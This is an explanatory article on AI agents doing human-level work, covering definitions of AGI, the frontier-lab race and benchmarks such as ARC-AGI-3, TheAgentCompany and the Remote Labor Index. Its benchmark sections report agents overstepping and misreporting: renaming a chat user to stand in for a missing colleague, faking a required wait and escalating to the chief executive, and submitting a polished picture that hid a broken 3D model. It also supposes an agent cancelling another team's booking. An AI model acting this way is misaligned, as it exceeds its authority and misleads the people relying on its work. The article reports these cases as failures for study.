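# Human-level agentic labour and the race to build it

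## What human-level agentic labour means

Human-level agentic labour is work in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system takes a goal, acts over many steps and copes with the unexpected about as well as a competent adult employee. By most accounts, no AI system could do this across most kinds of work as of October 2026. The phrase is a description rather than a standard term. Companies trying to build such a system talk about artificial general intelligence (AGI) or an AI coworker, and survey researchers use other terms. The meanings of these terms overlap but differ, so the same forecast can be right for one and wrong for another.

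### Models, agents, scaffolds and compute

A model is a computer program that turns an input into an output using a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Programmers do not write its rules by hand. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers make one. In pre-training, they feed the model billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes a mistake. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they refine the model, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer or that a program can check, such as a correct calculation. A large language model is a model trained on large amounts of text. On its own, it receives a question, produces an answer and stops.

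An AI agent is a language model connected to tools (a browser, files, code, messages) and run in a loop. Software gives the model a goal and a list of the tools. The model writes a request, such as to open a calendar, and the software carries it out and adds the result to the model's next input. This cycle repeats until the model reports that the work is finished or the software reaches a limit on time or money.

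That software is the scaffold, also called a harness. It supplies the tools, the instructions and any record the model has of earlier work, and it can greatly change the outcome. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024) reported in *Situational Awareness* that GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, solved about 2% of the problems in a test drawn from real software projects, and 14% to 23% inside the scaffold of a coding agent called Devin. Those figures are long out of date as a measure of ability, but they still show why a test score reflects both the model and its scaffold.

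Compute is the processing capacity that developers use to train and run models, including the chips and the software and buildings that keep them working. An agent that works for hours runs its model repeatedly, so longer jobs cost more. Aschenbrenner roughly converts tokens, which are words or fragments of words, into working time by assuming that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute. At that rate, a few hundred tokens correspond to a few minutes of work, and several million to some months. Whether machines meet a definition that requires them to be cheaper than people therefore depends on the price of compute as well as on what models can do.

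### Definitions of the target

OpenAI's Charter, published in April 2018, gives the best-known definition of AGI: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) described this as making machines smarter than people. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses nearly the same wording, defining AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". Being smarter than humans is different from outperforming them at work, because a very clever system with no memory of last week and no access to the firm's files would be a poor employee.

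OpenAI's founders have also varied how much autonomy their descriptions of AGI require. In *The OpenAI Mission*, Brockman and Sutskever wrote of "automated systems", whereas the Charter refers to highly autonomous ones. Payroll software, for example, is automated but not meaningfully autonomous. By April 2026, Altman (2026) had restated the company's AGI mission in *Our principles* without defining AGI. The Charter also doesn't specify whether "most" refers to tasks, hours or wages, each of which would give a different threshold. The definition has practical consequences because a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft has contained a clause that depends on what counts as AGI.

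Aschenbrenner described a drop-in remote worker, which he thought could plausibly exist by 2027. This agent would join a company, go through the same induction as a human recruit, message colleagues, use the company's software and work independently for weeks to finish a project. He thought the chatbots of 2024 fell short of this because they lacked knowledge of the particular firm, the ability to reason and correct errors over long stretches, and the ability to use a computer as a person does. The agent would be able to do "all the jobs that could be done remotely". He excluded robotics, which he thought might take longer, and allowed that regulation or social choice might hold back use in medicine and law.

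Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed thousands of researchers about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) used the same definition in a survey of 352 researchers. Respondents were to ignore tasks for which being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service, and to consider what is feasible rather than what firms have adopted. The standard is severe because HLMI would not have arrived if people remained better, or merely cheaper, at even one obscure task, though the same machines might have met the Charter's definition years before.

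The abbreviation HLMI does not mean the same thing in every survey. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey, also used HLMI, but for most respondents it stood for human-level machine intelligence, defined as machines that collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them in 2019. That definition has no condition on cost.

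Grace and colleagues also asked about full automation of labour, the point at which machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, HLMI should bring full or nearly full automation. Yet respondents expected full automation decades later than HLMI. Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap. Possible explanations they considered include that people think of physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task", or that they predict what employers would actually do rather than what is feasible.

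| Term | Tasks or whole jobs | Mental or physical work | Condition on cost | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI (OpenAI's Charter) | Most economically valuable work | Not stated | None | "Highly autonomous" |
| Drop-in remote worker (Aschenbrenner) | Whole jobs | Work done at a computer | None | Weeks alone on a project |
| High-level machine intelligence (Grace and colleagues) | Every task | Both, by its wording | Cheaper than people | "Unaided" |
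| Human-level machine intelligence (*Forecasting AI Progress*) | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks | Both, by its wording | None | Not stated |
| Full automation of labour (Grace and colleagues) | Every occupation | Both; surgeons and truck drivers were among the examples | Cheaper than people | "Unaided" |
| Human-level agentic labour | Work given as a goal, within a job | Mostly work done at a computer | None | That of a competent employee |

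Human-level agentic labour is closest to the drop-in remote worker. It is a lower standard than HLMI, since an employee need not be the best at anything. But the system also has to cope when the work differs from how it was described, which the Charter's definition does not require.

### Common sense

People usually call that kind of coping common sense, meaning the unstated knowledge of things, people and institutions that adults share, and the judgement of when it applies. In "Programs with Common Sense" (1959), John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, proposed a program called the advice taker. A user would improve its behaviour by telling it facts about its surroundings and what was wanted, and would need little or no knowledge of how it worked. The program therefore had to fill in what the user left out. McCarthy's criterion was that it should deduce for itself "a sufficiently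 wide class of immediate consequences" of what it was told and what it already knew.

McCarthy expected to supply the knowledge as explicit statements from which a program could reason. Language models instead learned from patterns in vast amounts of text, and absorbed many everyday facts that no engineer had written down as rules. Common sense also requires judgement, which is harder to find in these models. Any instruction has endless consequences, most of them useless, and a sensible person attends to the few that matter. Bengio and colleagues noted in February 2026 that leading systems excelled at expert questions but still struggled with physical space, unfamiliar interfaces and recovering from basic errors in longer tasks.

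Common sense matters far more for an agent than for a chatbot. A person can read a chatbot's foolish answer and discard it, but an agent's foolish step may already have sent a message or deleted a file, and the agent builds its next step on the result. A system that chooses correctly 99% of the time has only about a 37% chance of completing a hundred steps without a mistake, if mistakes are independent. People make mistakes at least as often in ordinary office work, but they manage because they notice when something looks wrong and go back. A large part of common sense for a worker is therefore the ability to notice mistakes.

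Common sense is also distinct from knowledge of a particular workplace, which general training cannot provide. Aschenbrenner compared GPT-4 to a bright recruit who had arrived five minutes earlier and had not yet read a document or met the team. The programmer ezyang (2026), on his blog, compared coding assistants with a very senior engineer hired to lead a project of several years. The engineer would first read the code and documents, talk to people, shadow colleagues and take on small jobs, whereas a coding assistant asks at most a question or two before it starts coding.

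Memory also matters. The essay *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* compares present agents to an office worker with severe amnesia, who could follow written instructions but would never learn which mistakes keep recurring. Even data entry has unusual cases, and the essay says that writing longer instructions to cover them all is maddening for the supervisor. Workers learn local facts through induction and memory, but they need common sense to realise that there is a local fact to find.

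### An office request

Suppose a manager writes to an assistant, "Book the usual room for Thursday's review", and the calendar shows that somebody else already has the room. A competent adult with a few weeks in the office would handle it roughly like this:

- She infers that the manager means the coming Thursday, the team's own review and its normal hour. She also infers the purpose, which is that a dozen people can sit down together and see a screen. The particular room is probably a means to that.
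- She checks old invitations to find out which room is "usual", and she looks at who holds the booking. It may be the manager's own deputy, who has reserved the room for this very review. If not, she looks for a free room of similar size and makes sure that it has video if anyone is joining from elsewhere.
- She asks only if the choice would cost somebody something. If an equivalent room is free next door, she books it, says so in one line and mentions that it is easy to change. If the only free room seats six, she puts a single question to the manager: a smaller room on Thursday, or the usual one on Friday morning?
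- She leaves the other team's booking alone, even if the software would let her delete it. She does not lean on them in the manager's name, shift the review to another day on her own authority or hire a hotel suite. Nor does she read the manager's other appointments out of curiosity.

An agent can fail here by doing too little or too much. It can report that the room is unavailable and stop, which is harmless but unhelpful. Or it can cancel the other team's meeting and book the room, which does exactly what the manager's message asked and breaks no rule stated in it. An automatic check on whether the right room was reserved for the right hour would pass that agent and fail the assistant who found a good room next door. Adults know not to cancel the meeting because they know what a booking is for and how colleagues treat one another.

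### Worker or tool

Some critics argue that the word "worker" leads developers to imagine a person and therefore to build in a person's independence, with standing goals and free access to the firm's accounts. Much of the work may not need that independence. A program that reads invoices and flags unusual ones does not need an inbox or a plan for next week. Some of these critics prefer a model associated with the engineer Eric Drexler, in which companies supply AI as a range of bounded services, and they think it is safer. Others make the complaint about employers. A firm designs a role around what one person can do, so the role reflects the firm's habits as much as its needs, and using a machine to fill it may be an indirect way to meet those needs.

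Employers do, however, hire for whole jobs. They advertise posts, pay salaries and hand out logins, and they can adopt a system that fits these arrangements without redesigning anything. Aschenbrenner predicted that firms would have to laboriously rebuild their workflows to get value from weaker systems, but could use a drop-in worker almost immediately.

How well a machine would fit is less certain than that suggests. Willison (2026) quotes Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as saying that many people at the company connect their ChatGPT to Slack, an office messaging service. Brockman said colleagues really dislike it when somebody's ChatGPT asks them for help, even with work they would happily do if the coworker asked. This is one executive's impression of one company. Still, employees get a good deal done through small favours, and colleagues do not extend the same goodwill to an agent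 just because it uses an employee's login.

The commercial reply explains why companies would want to sell a worker, but it does not show that the job requires a worker's full freedom. Human employees have spending limits, restricted permissions and managers who must approve things, and a firm could buy a whole job's worth of work from a system while holding it to tighter limits. How much work a system can do is separate from how much latitude its owner gives it, and the critics are right that calling the system a "worker" tends to blur this distinction.

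### The competitors and the prize

Only a few companies are frontier developers, meaning they train models at or near the best current capability. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Google makes Gemini, and Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees, makes Claude. Meta, which owns Facebook, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, also train large models. The leading Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen), Moonshot AI (Kimi), Zhipu (GLM), Tencent (Hunyuan) and ByteDance (Doubao). Bengio and colleagues list models from all six alongside the American ones. By their account, developing a leading system from scratch cost hundreds of millions of dollars, which keeps the field small.

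These companies are trying to build a system that could do much of the work employers now pay salaries for, and the value of that system is hard to separate from the race to build it. OpenAI linked the two from the start. Its Charter, which defines AGI by economically valuable work, also expresses concern about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It commits OpenAI to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first, which would typically mean a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Brockman and Sutskever gave their version of the definition in the post announcing a new legal structure for OpenAI, whose stated purpose was in particular to raise more capital. Investors who fund OpenAI's purchases of compute are paying for a system that does not exist yet. In 2026 Altman acknowledged that "buying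 huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small" looks weird, and explained it by a belief in future prosperity for everyone.

The advantage of being first depends partly on whether the value of agents arrives gradually or suddenly. If each improvement brought a little more revenue, a company six months behind would lose about six months of that extra revenue. Aschenbrenner suspected a jump, because firms might still be adapting their workflows to weaker systems when a drop-in worker made the adapting unnecessary. His argument is speculative, and even if he is right, a lead might not last. But a developer who believes it has a reason to spend early and heavily, and its rivals have a reason to match that spending. Aschenbrenner also observed that the laboratories had stopped publishing their important methods. A company that falls behind can no longer learn a rival's methods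 from its papers, though it can try to hire people who know them.

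## Tests of common sense

Researchers were testing machines for common sense long before anyone could build a useful AI agent. The early tests were short written questions with one right answer. More recent tests require a model to act in an unfamiliar game or a simulated office. By autumn 2026, the best models matched or beat people on the best-known written tests and on one demanding set of games. It is much less clear how well those scores predict performance in a job.

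### Winograd schemas and their successors

In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test built from pairs of almost identical sentences. His best-known example is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it is too large." The reader has to say what is too large. The answer is the trophy, but it becomes the suitcase if "large" is changed to "small". Most people resolve the pronoun without noticing that it was ambiguous. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) puts human accuracy at around 95%, compared with 50% for guessing.

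Grammar does not determine the answer, because both sentences have the same grammar. A rule such as "choose the nearest noun" is right for one sentence and wrong for the other, and the test used one sentence from each pair, picked at random. Levesque also ruled out pairs that a program could solve by word association. For example, a sentence about a racecar passing a school bus because "it" was going so fast would not qualify, since "racecar" and "fast" often appear together. The remaining pairs seemed to require knowledge of the world, such as how objects fit into containers, what blocks a view, or who ought to be grateful to whom.

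For years programs did little better than guess. Six systems entered the only competition, in 2016, and the best scored 58% on a preliminary set of pronoun questions. Large language models then raised scores within months. They had learned in pre-training which words fit which contexts, and researchers fine-tuned some of them by training them further on a narrower set of similar problems. Kocijan's team reached 72.5% in May 2019. By November another team had reached 90.1% with RoBERTa, a fine-tuned language model. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) describes RoBERTa's accuracy as human-like.

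Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, who had worked with Levesque to develop the test, helped write the 2022 paper that called it defeated. In their view, machines had passed without gaining the ability the test was meant to detect. Some sentences were easier than intended, and simple word patterns are enough to solve 37 of the 273 in the standard set. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and "it" must be repaired. A machine can guess that "it" is the roof because people talk about repairing roofs far more than trees. The paper also cites experiments by Yanai Elazar's team, who attributed the models' success to lax scoring, leftover clues and knowledge absorbed from training text. When the team corrected for these, the models' performance dropped significantly. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis in 2011 that the challenge would attract clever tricks for one narrow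 kind of question.

This shows that the test was weaker than its designers believed, not that language models lack everyday knowledge. The foolish answers the 2022 paper lists came from systems long out of date.

Researchers designed two successors to be harder to game. The team that had reached 90.1% built WinoGrande from tens of thousands of Winograd-style problems written by crowd workers. Kocijan and colleagues object that these problems are often flawed and do not come close to meeting Levesque's conditions. HellaSwag, which Rowan Zellers and colleagues published in 2019, gives the start of an everyday scene and four possible continuations. A program wrote the three wrong ones, and the researchers kept those that fooled existing models but looked absurd to people. People scored above 95%, and the best models at the time scored below 50%. In 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored about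 95%.

### Everyday reasoning in 2026

SimpleBench, a similar current test, has more than 200 multiple-choice questions about space and time, social situations and misleading wording. One published example looks like an arithmetic problem about ice cubes dropped into a hot frying pan, but the sensible answer is that none of them is still whole. People without specialist knowledge averaged 83.7%, while the best of the 13 models in the original comparison, OpenAI's o1-preview, scored 41.7%.

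That subtitle is now out of date. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview had reached 76.4% by November 2025, and Mikhail Doroshenko's newsletter listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 81.9% in June 2026. Tabbit, a secondary site that reports the leaderboard, listed Claude Fable 5.1 at 86.6% and GPT-6 Astra Pro at 86.5% in September.

Those two scores are above the human average, but that average is imprecise. It comes from 225 answers, 25 from each of nine people. Even if every answer were independent, sampling error would leave a range of roughly 79% to 89%, and differences between the nine people make it wider. A three-point lead is therefore too small to show that the models reason better than ordinary adults, though the scores do show that the large gap of two years earlier has closed.

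### ARC-AGI-3 and the claim about AGI

ARC-AGI-3 consists of abstract, turn-based games without instructions. The player has to find out what each action does, what counts as winning and how to get there. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, explains how it set the human baseline in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. About 500 members of the public played, none of them selected for skill at puzzles. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who finished it. Because this excludes people who gave up or failed, it is a stricter standard than the performance of a typical player. The foundation's statement that humans can solve every game does not mean that each person solved them all.

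When the test came out in March 2026, the highest score among leading models was 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6, R&D World reported. ARC Prize measured Claude Opus 5 at 30.16% in July. On 3 September it published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%.

The difference lies in how the harness handles memory. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, the model writes its own visible notes and carries them forward through the game. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, it preserves the hidden reasoning from earlier turns and condenses the conversation when it grows long, which is called compaction. Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness at the highest reasoning setting, at a cost of about $26,000. It scored 99.9% with the adapter at a lower setting, at a cost of about $19,000. With the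 reasoning setting at "none", it still scored 96.7% with the adapter, which TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out is 34 points above its best result in the Standard harness.

OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates" ARC-AGI-3, and the model's 99.9% score became part of an argument over whether the company had reached AGI. Much of the coverage compared it with the 7.8% scored by an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW also printed that comparison, and later explained that Sol's score came from the Standard harness. With both models on that harness, the rise was from 7.8% to 62.7%. ARC Prize called the results a major milestone but added that "we are not claiming that it is AGI", and recalled that it had ruled out inferring AGI from success on the test when it launched it. The Spanish newspaper *Expansión* reported in September that Gary Marcus, a critic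 of language models and another co-author of the 2022 Winograd paper, also disputed that Astra was AGI.

Part of this argument is about whether scores achieved with a harness should count. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the Standard conditions, and according to The Decoder, this is why ARC Prize had excluded outside software from official scores. OpenAI had argued the opposite in July. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that Sol solved all six of its levels once it could retain its reasoning and use compaction.

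ARC Prize's position is stronger for comparing different companies' models, but OpenAI's is stronger for judging what a system could do at work, because an employee does not lose her train of thought after every action and an employer would buy the model with its memory features switched on. ARC Prize says the adapter supplies memory, not hints about the games. The foundation now publishes both kinds of score.

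A perfect score on these games would not meet either ARC Prize's or OpenAI's definition of AGI. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, while OpenAI's Charter defines it by economically valuable work. ARC Prize notes that the games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals, unlike the real world. The games also rely only on very basic prior knowledge, so a player needs to know nothing about offices, money or manners.

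Within those limits, Astra's result is strong evidence of an ability that earlier agents lacked. With the adapter and the highest reasoning setting, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. In a separate trial where it could also write and run code, it built a program to navigate the maze, added rules for combat and then for the patrols, and compared its predictions with what happened. Much of coping with the unexpected is learning how an unfamiliar system works and noticing when one has misunderstood it. But a system could do this very well and still lack the common sense not to delete another team's room booking.

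### A simulated software firm

Testing for that kind of mistake requires a setting more like an office. *TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) simulates a small software firm with a code repository, shared documents, a project tracker and a chat service. Language models play the colleagues, each with a name, a job and responsibilities. The agent being tested has a browser, a code editor and a command line.

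Twenty students, engineers and managers spent about 3,000 hours writing 175 tasks, using a US Department of Labor database of what people do in their jobs. Software engineering accounts for 69 of them, and others cover project management, personnel, finance and administration. In one finance task, the agent fills in part of a tax form from the company's records and asks the finance director about two ambiguous points. Correct answers earn five points and contacting the right director earns three.

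A task counts as complete only if the agent passes every checkpoint. Xu and colleagues also report a partial score. Half of it comes from the share of points earned and half from finishing the whole task. An agent that moved unfinished work into the next planning period and notified the people concerned, but failed to produce the report, earned four points out of eight and a partial score of 25%.

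When the test was first published in December 2024, the best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, completed 24.0% of the tasks. In a revised version, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 30.3%, or 53 of the 175, and scored 39.3% with partial credit. Both models are now several generations old, so neither figure is an estimate of what a late-2026 agent could do. Other researchers still use the simulated firm. *TheMCPCompany* (2025) builds on it because it is closer to real applications than other tests are. The failures are still useful examples because many had little to do with technical skill.

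- One agent asked a colleague whom it should introduce itself to next. He suggested Chen Xinyi and explained why she would be a good person to meet. The agent never contacted her and treated the task as finished.
- Another could not find the right person on the chat service, so it gave a different user that person's name.
- A third had instructions to message a colleague and go to the chief executive if there was no reply after ten minutes. It simulated the ten minutes and went straight to the chief executive. Boxuan Li, one of the researchers, told PYMNTS's *Are AI Agents Ready to Take Over Human Work?* that the agent had been able to wait and "just decided not to".
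- Some agents could not get past a welcome message on the document site because they failed to close it.

PYMNTS lists a lack of common sense among the causes of failure, along with poor social skills, incompetent browsing and self-deception. The revised paper drops common sense as a heading and keeps the other three. The welcome message is the weakest example of a lack of common sense. The agent that got stuck was reading web pages as text, and an agent that could see the page had much less trouble, so the fault lay largely in the scaffold. The renamed user and the imaginary ten minutes are stronger examples, because in both cases the agent produced something that resembled the required step but missed the reason for it. The ten minutes were meant to give a colleague time to answer.

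The models also did better at software engineering than at administration and finance, where many completed no tasks. Most people would find the software engineering harder. Xu and colleagues suggest that developers have concentrated on coding tests and have plenty of public code to train on, while the records of ordinary office work stay inside companies. They did not test this explanation, but it fits the idea that models learn common sense most easily in areas where people have written a lot down.

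The study has no human baseline because the researchers could not afford one. An employee would presumably finish far more than 30% of the tasks, but nobody knows how many, and the researchers planted traps that could catch people too. The simulated colleagues, such as the finance director, are also easier to deal with than real ones because they have no other work to interrupt. Brockman found that people at OpenAI resent interruptions.

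### From a score to a worker

Test-takers know that each question contains something to find, so a model can do well on 200 SimpleBench questions by treating every odd detail as a possible trick. The right answer is also always among the options. At work, a model gets no warning that a request may contain a problem. "Book the usual room" reads the same whether the room is free or taken.

An agent also has to carry out ordinary requests without querying them. Suppose two in every hundred requests hide a real problem, and an agent catches 90% of these but also queries 10% of the ordinary requests. It would interrupt its manager about twelve times per hundred requests, and about ten of those interruptions would be needless, so the manager might well switch it off. A test made up entirely of tricky questions would measure the 90% but not the needless interruptions.

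TheAgentCompany comes closer to real work because its traps are unannounced. However, it words its instructions so that a person could finish without going back to whoever set the task, and it leaves vaguer requests for later versions. A checkpoint also covers only what its designer thought to check. Other researchers have therefore turned to jobs that clients had paid for, as in the Remote Labor Index, or to running a real business, as in Anthropic's Project Vend.

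Failing an easy test is more informative than passing one. A system that cannot tell whether the trophy or the suitcase is too large lacks something that an office worker needs, but one that passes may have learned to do so in a way that doesn't help with the next problem, as happened with the Winograd schemas. This gives sceptics only limited support, though. Researchers built each of these tests around something that was easy for people and hard for models, and models caught up every time, in about six months on ARC-AGI-3. That record is hard to explain by flaws in the tests alone.

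### How far adults agree

"Adult level" is not a single standard, because adults disagree about what is obvious. Mark Whiting and Duncan Watts studied this disagreement by asking people about thousands of ordinary statements, and later applied the method to language models. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (Nguyen, Watts and Whiting, 2025) used 4,407 statements and 2,046 people recruited online. Each person saw 50 statements and said whether they agreed with each one and whether they thought most other people would. For example, 12 out of 21 people agreed with "Eighty percent of success is showing up".

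From these answers the researchers calculated two numbers for each person. Consensus is the share of statements on which the person sided with the majority. Awareness is the share on which the person correctly predicted the majority's view. The overall score, which they call commonsensicality, is the geometric mean of the two:

commonsensicality = √(consensus × awareness)

A person with a consensus of 64% and an awareness of 81% would score 72%. People's scores varied widely, so the researchers compared each of 35 models with the range of human scores instead of setting a single pass mark. Twenty-five models scored below the human median. The highest-scoring model, Mixtral-8x22B from the French company Mistral, scored above 64.5% of the participants, while Claude 3 Opus scored above only about a third. In the 2026 journal version of *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans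 and large language models*, GPT-4o scored below two-thirds of the participants. Most of these models are old, so the results are little evidence of how Astra or Fable 5.1 would score.

The measure also rewards agreement with the majority, so somebody who is right when most people are wrong loses points. That majority is drawn from English speakers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks for pay. The journal version leaves open how GPT-4o would rank against other groups, such as American college students.

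People still disagree a lot about what is common sense. When Nguyen and colleagues split the participants randomly into two halves and compared how commonsensical each half found the same statements, the correlation was only 0.60, where 1 would be perfect agreement. People agreed more on facts than on opinions, and more on the physical world than on social life. So adults share a fairly definite standard for trophies and suitcases, but a much looser one for when to interrupt a manager or how hard to press a colleague. A developer who claims that a system has adult-level common sense in an office would have to specify which adults set the standard.

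Employers already benefit to some extent from this variety among their staff. They can assign tactful people to deal with customers, and colleagues with different ideas of what is obvious catch one another's mistakes. Copies of one model offer less of this benefit. Nguyen and colleagues treated each model's answer probabilities as the views of an imaginary population. For many models that population was nearly unanimous, which the researchers think is probably a result of post-training. If a firm replaced a hundred average employees with a hundred copies of an equally average model, every department might make the same mistake, with nobody in a position to notice it.

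## Tests of AI agents on paid work

TheAgentCompany uses invented tasks that no client paid for. The Remote Labor Index (RLI) uses 240 projects, most of which freelancers completed for paying clients. Human judges compare each freelancer's work with what an AI agent produces from the same brief. By summer 2026, the best agent matched the professional on about one project in six. Older models had already scored 30% and 74% on other tests of professional work, so scores depend a good deal on each test's tasks and how its designers mark them.

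### The Remote Labor Index

In October 2025, researchers at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers, published the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). They started from the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers. They dropped categories that involve physical labour, teamwork or talking to the client, and those where nobody can judge the result immediately, such as improving a website's search ranking. They then recruited 358 experienced freelancers and bought samples of their past work, for $41 each on average. After removing unsuitable projects and adding a few dozen from elsewhere, they had 240 projects in 23 categories.

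Each project consists of a brief, the client's files and the deliverable the professional produced. In one, the client wants an engagement ring's emerald-cut stone replaced with a marquise-cut one, shown as a 3D model and in realistic pictures in rose and yellow gold. In another, the client wants a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company, set to a voiceover. The collection leans towards visual and audio work, partly because evaluators had to be able to inspect every result in a web browser.

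The projects took the freelancers 28.9 hours on average, at an average price of $632.60. The medians are much lower, at 11.5 hours and $200, because a few large commissions pull the averages up. The longest project took 450 hours. The freelancers reported all these figures themselves, and completion times are missing for 16% of the projects. Still, longer projects fairly consistently had higher prices, and the average time is similar to that of 275 jobs done by a random sample of Upwork freelancers. The projects are therefore about the same size as ordinary freelance jobs, though they are not typical in the type of work.

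Three evaluators compare each AI deliverable with the professional's, judging as a reasonable client would. Each decides whether the client would reject the AI's work, accept it as equal to the professional's, or find it better. The majority verdict counts, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI equals or beats the professional. The researchers had tried detailed checklists, but found that a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional. Evaluators have up to 20 minutes per project. In the first round they took 11.4 minutes on average, often finishing early because one glaring fault was enough to decide the verdict.

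The evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but high agreement is easy to reach when almost every deliverable fails. Two judges who each accepted 3% of deliverables at random would also agree about 94% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues rechecked every AI success, and two of them re-examined 50 random comparisons without finding a success that the evaluators had missed. These audits are more convincing than the agreement rate, which the researchers expect to fall as AI work improves and its faults become harder to spot.

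### From 2.5% to 15.8%

Manus, the best of the six agents in the original comparison, completed six of the 240 projects (2.5%). Evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of the AI deliverables, missing parts in 35.7% and corrupted files in 17.6%. Some deliverables had more than one of these problems. Some videos ran for eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes. In some sets of architectural pictures, the house looked different from one view to the next. The successes included sound effects for a retro video game, logos, advertisements, written reports and interactive charts.

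Progress was slow at first, with Claude Opus 4.5 reaching 3.75% and Opus 4.6 reaching 4.17%. In summer 2026, the Center for AI Safety published results for three newer models: 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 16.1% for Claude Fable 5. The last figure covered only 218 of the 240 projects because the US government restricted access to Fable 5 before the evaluation was complete, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Fable 5 therefore completed 35 projects successfully, and its rate would have been 14.6% if it had failed all 22 missing projects.

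The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* now gives 15.8%, which corresponds to 38 of 240 projects. Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaderboard has the same figure at the top, but it has no margin of error and no entry for GPT-6 Astra or any later Claude model. With 240 projects, sampling error alone would leave a range of roughly 12% to 21%, so the difference between 15.8% and 16.1% is negligible, while the rise from 2.5% is far too large to be chance.

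Some of the rise may come from better conditions rather than better models. Agents in the first round typically had an hour and at most $30 of computing per project. By summer 2026 they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs, a powerful graphics chip where the work needed one, and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5. The researchers had also added a second agent that criticises the first one's work until it approves the work or the money runs out. They found that this improves results but don't say by how much. Longer time limits and more software were already in place when Opus 4.5 scored 3.75%, which suggests that those two changes did little on their own. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 both had the critic, but Fable 5 scored nearly twice as high, possibly helped by its larger budget.

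Even Fable 5's work often fell short on inspection. Its engagement ring looked much better than earlier attempts, but the prongs that hold the stone were crude. GPT-5.5's failure on a bathroom design was more worrying. It submitted an attractive picture from an image generator, but the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was untextured and badly misshapen. A client who looked only at the picture might have paid for the design.

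### What the percentage measures

Every project counts equally in the completion rate, so a $200 logo has the same weight as a commission worth thousands of dollars. Manus completed 2.5% of the projects in the original comparison but earned only 1.2% of their total value, or $1,720 of $143,991. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and xAI's Grok 4 each completed five projects, but Sonnet's were worth $1,280 and Grok's $858. The completion rate also doesn't measure the share of working hours completed, because a few very long projects account for a large part of the total hours.

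The 15.8% score is not a share of jobs either, because the index leaves out parts of a job such as finding clients, working out what they want and revising a design when they change their minds. It also leaves out project management, customer service and tutoring. But the researchers excluded content writing and related categories because AI could already do many of those projects, so a sample of everything sold on Upwork might well have produced a higher score.

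To put the results in money, Mazeika and colleagues also calculate what they call autoflation, the fall in the cost of the whole set when the client uses the cheapest acceptable method for each project:

autoflation = 1 − Σ min(cost of human, cost of cheapest successful AI) / Σ cost of human

If every AI fails on a project, the formula uses the human price and so leaves out what the client spent on the failed attempts and on discovering that they had failed. This omission hardly mattered in the first round, when an AI deliverable cost $2.34 on average, but it matters at current budgets. If an attempt cost $50 and one in six succeeded, the client would spend about $300 on computing for each usable result, more than the median human price, and would have to inspect about six deliverables to find it. The client would do better to give agents only the kinds of project they are good at, but would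 need to know in advance which ones those are.

### GDPval, APEX-Agents and OSWorld 2.0

Scores have been much higher on GDPval, a test that OpenAI developed. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), written for the research institute Epoch AI to compare three tests, describes how OpenAI built it. The company took the nine industries that contribute most to US output and chose 44 occupations in them that people do largely on computers. Experts wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, 1,320 in all. For example, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a quotation from a price list, and an investigator has to combine two field reports into one on an insurance claim. The tasks take professionals about seven hours on average.

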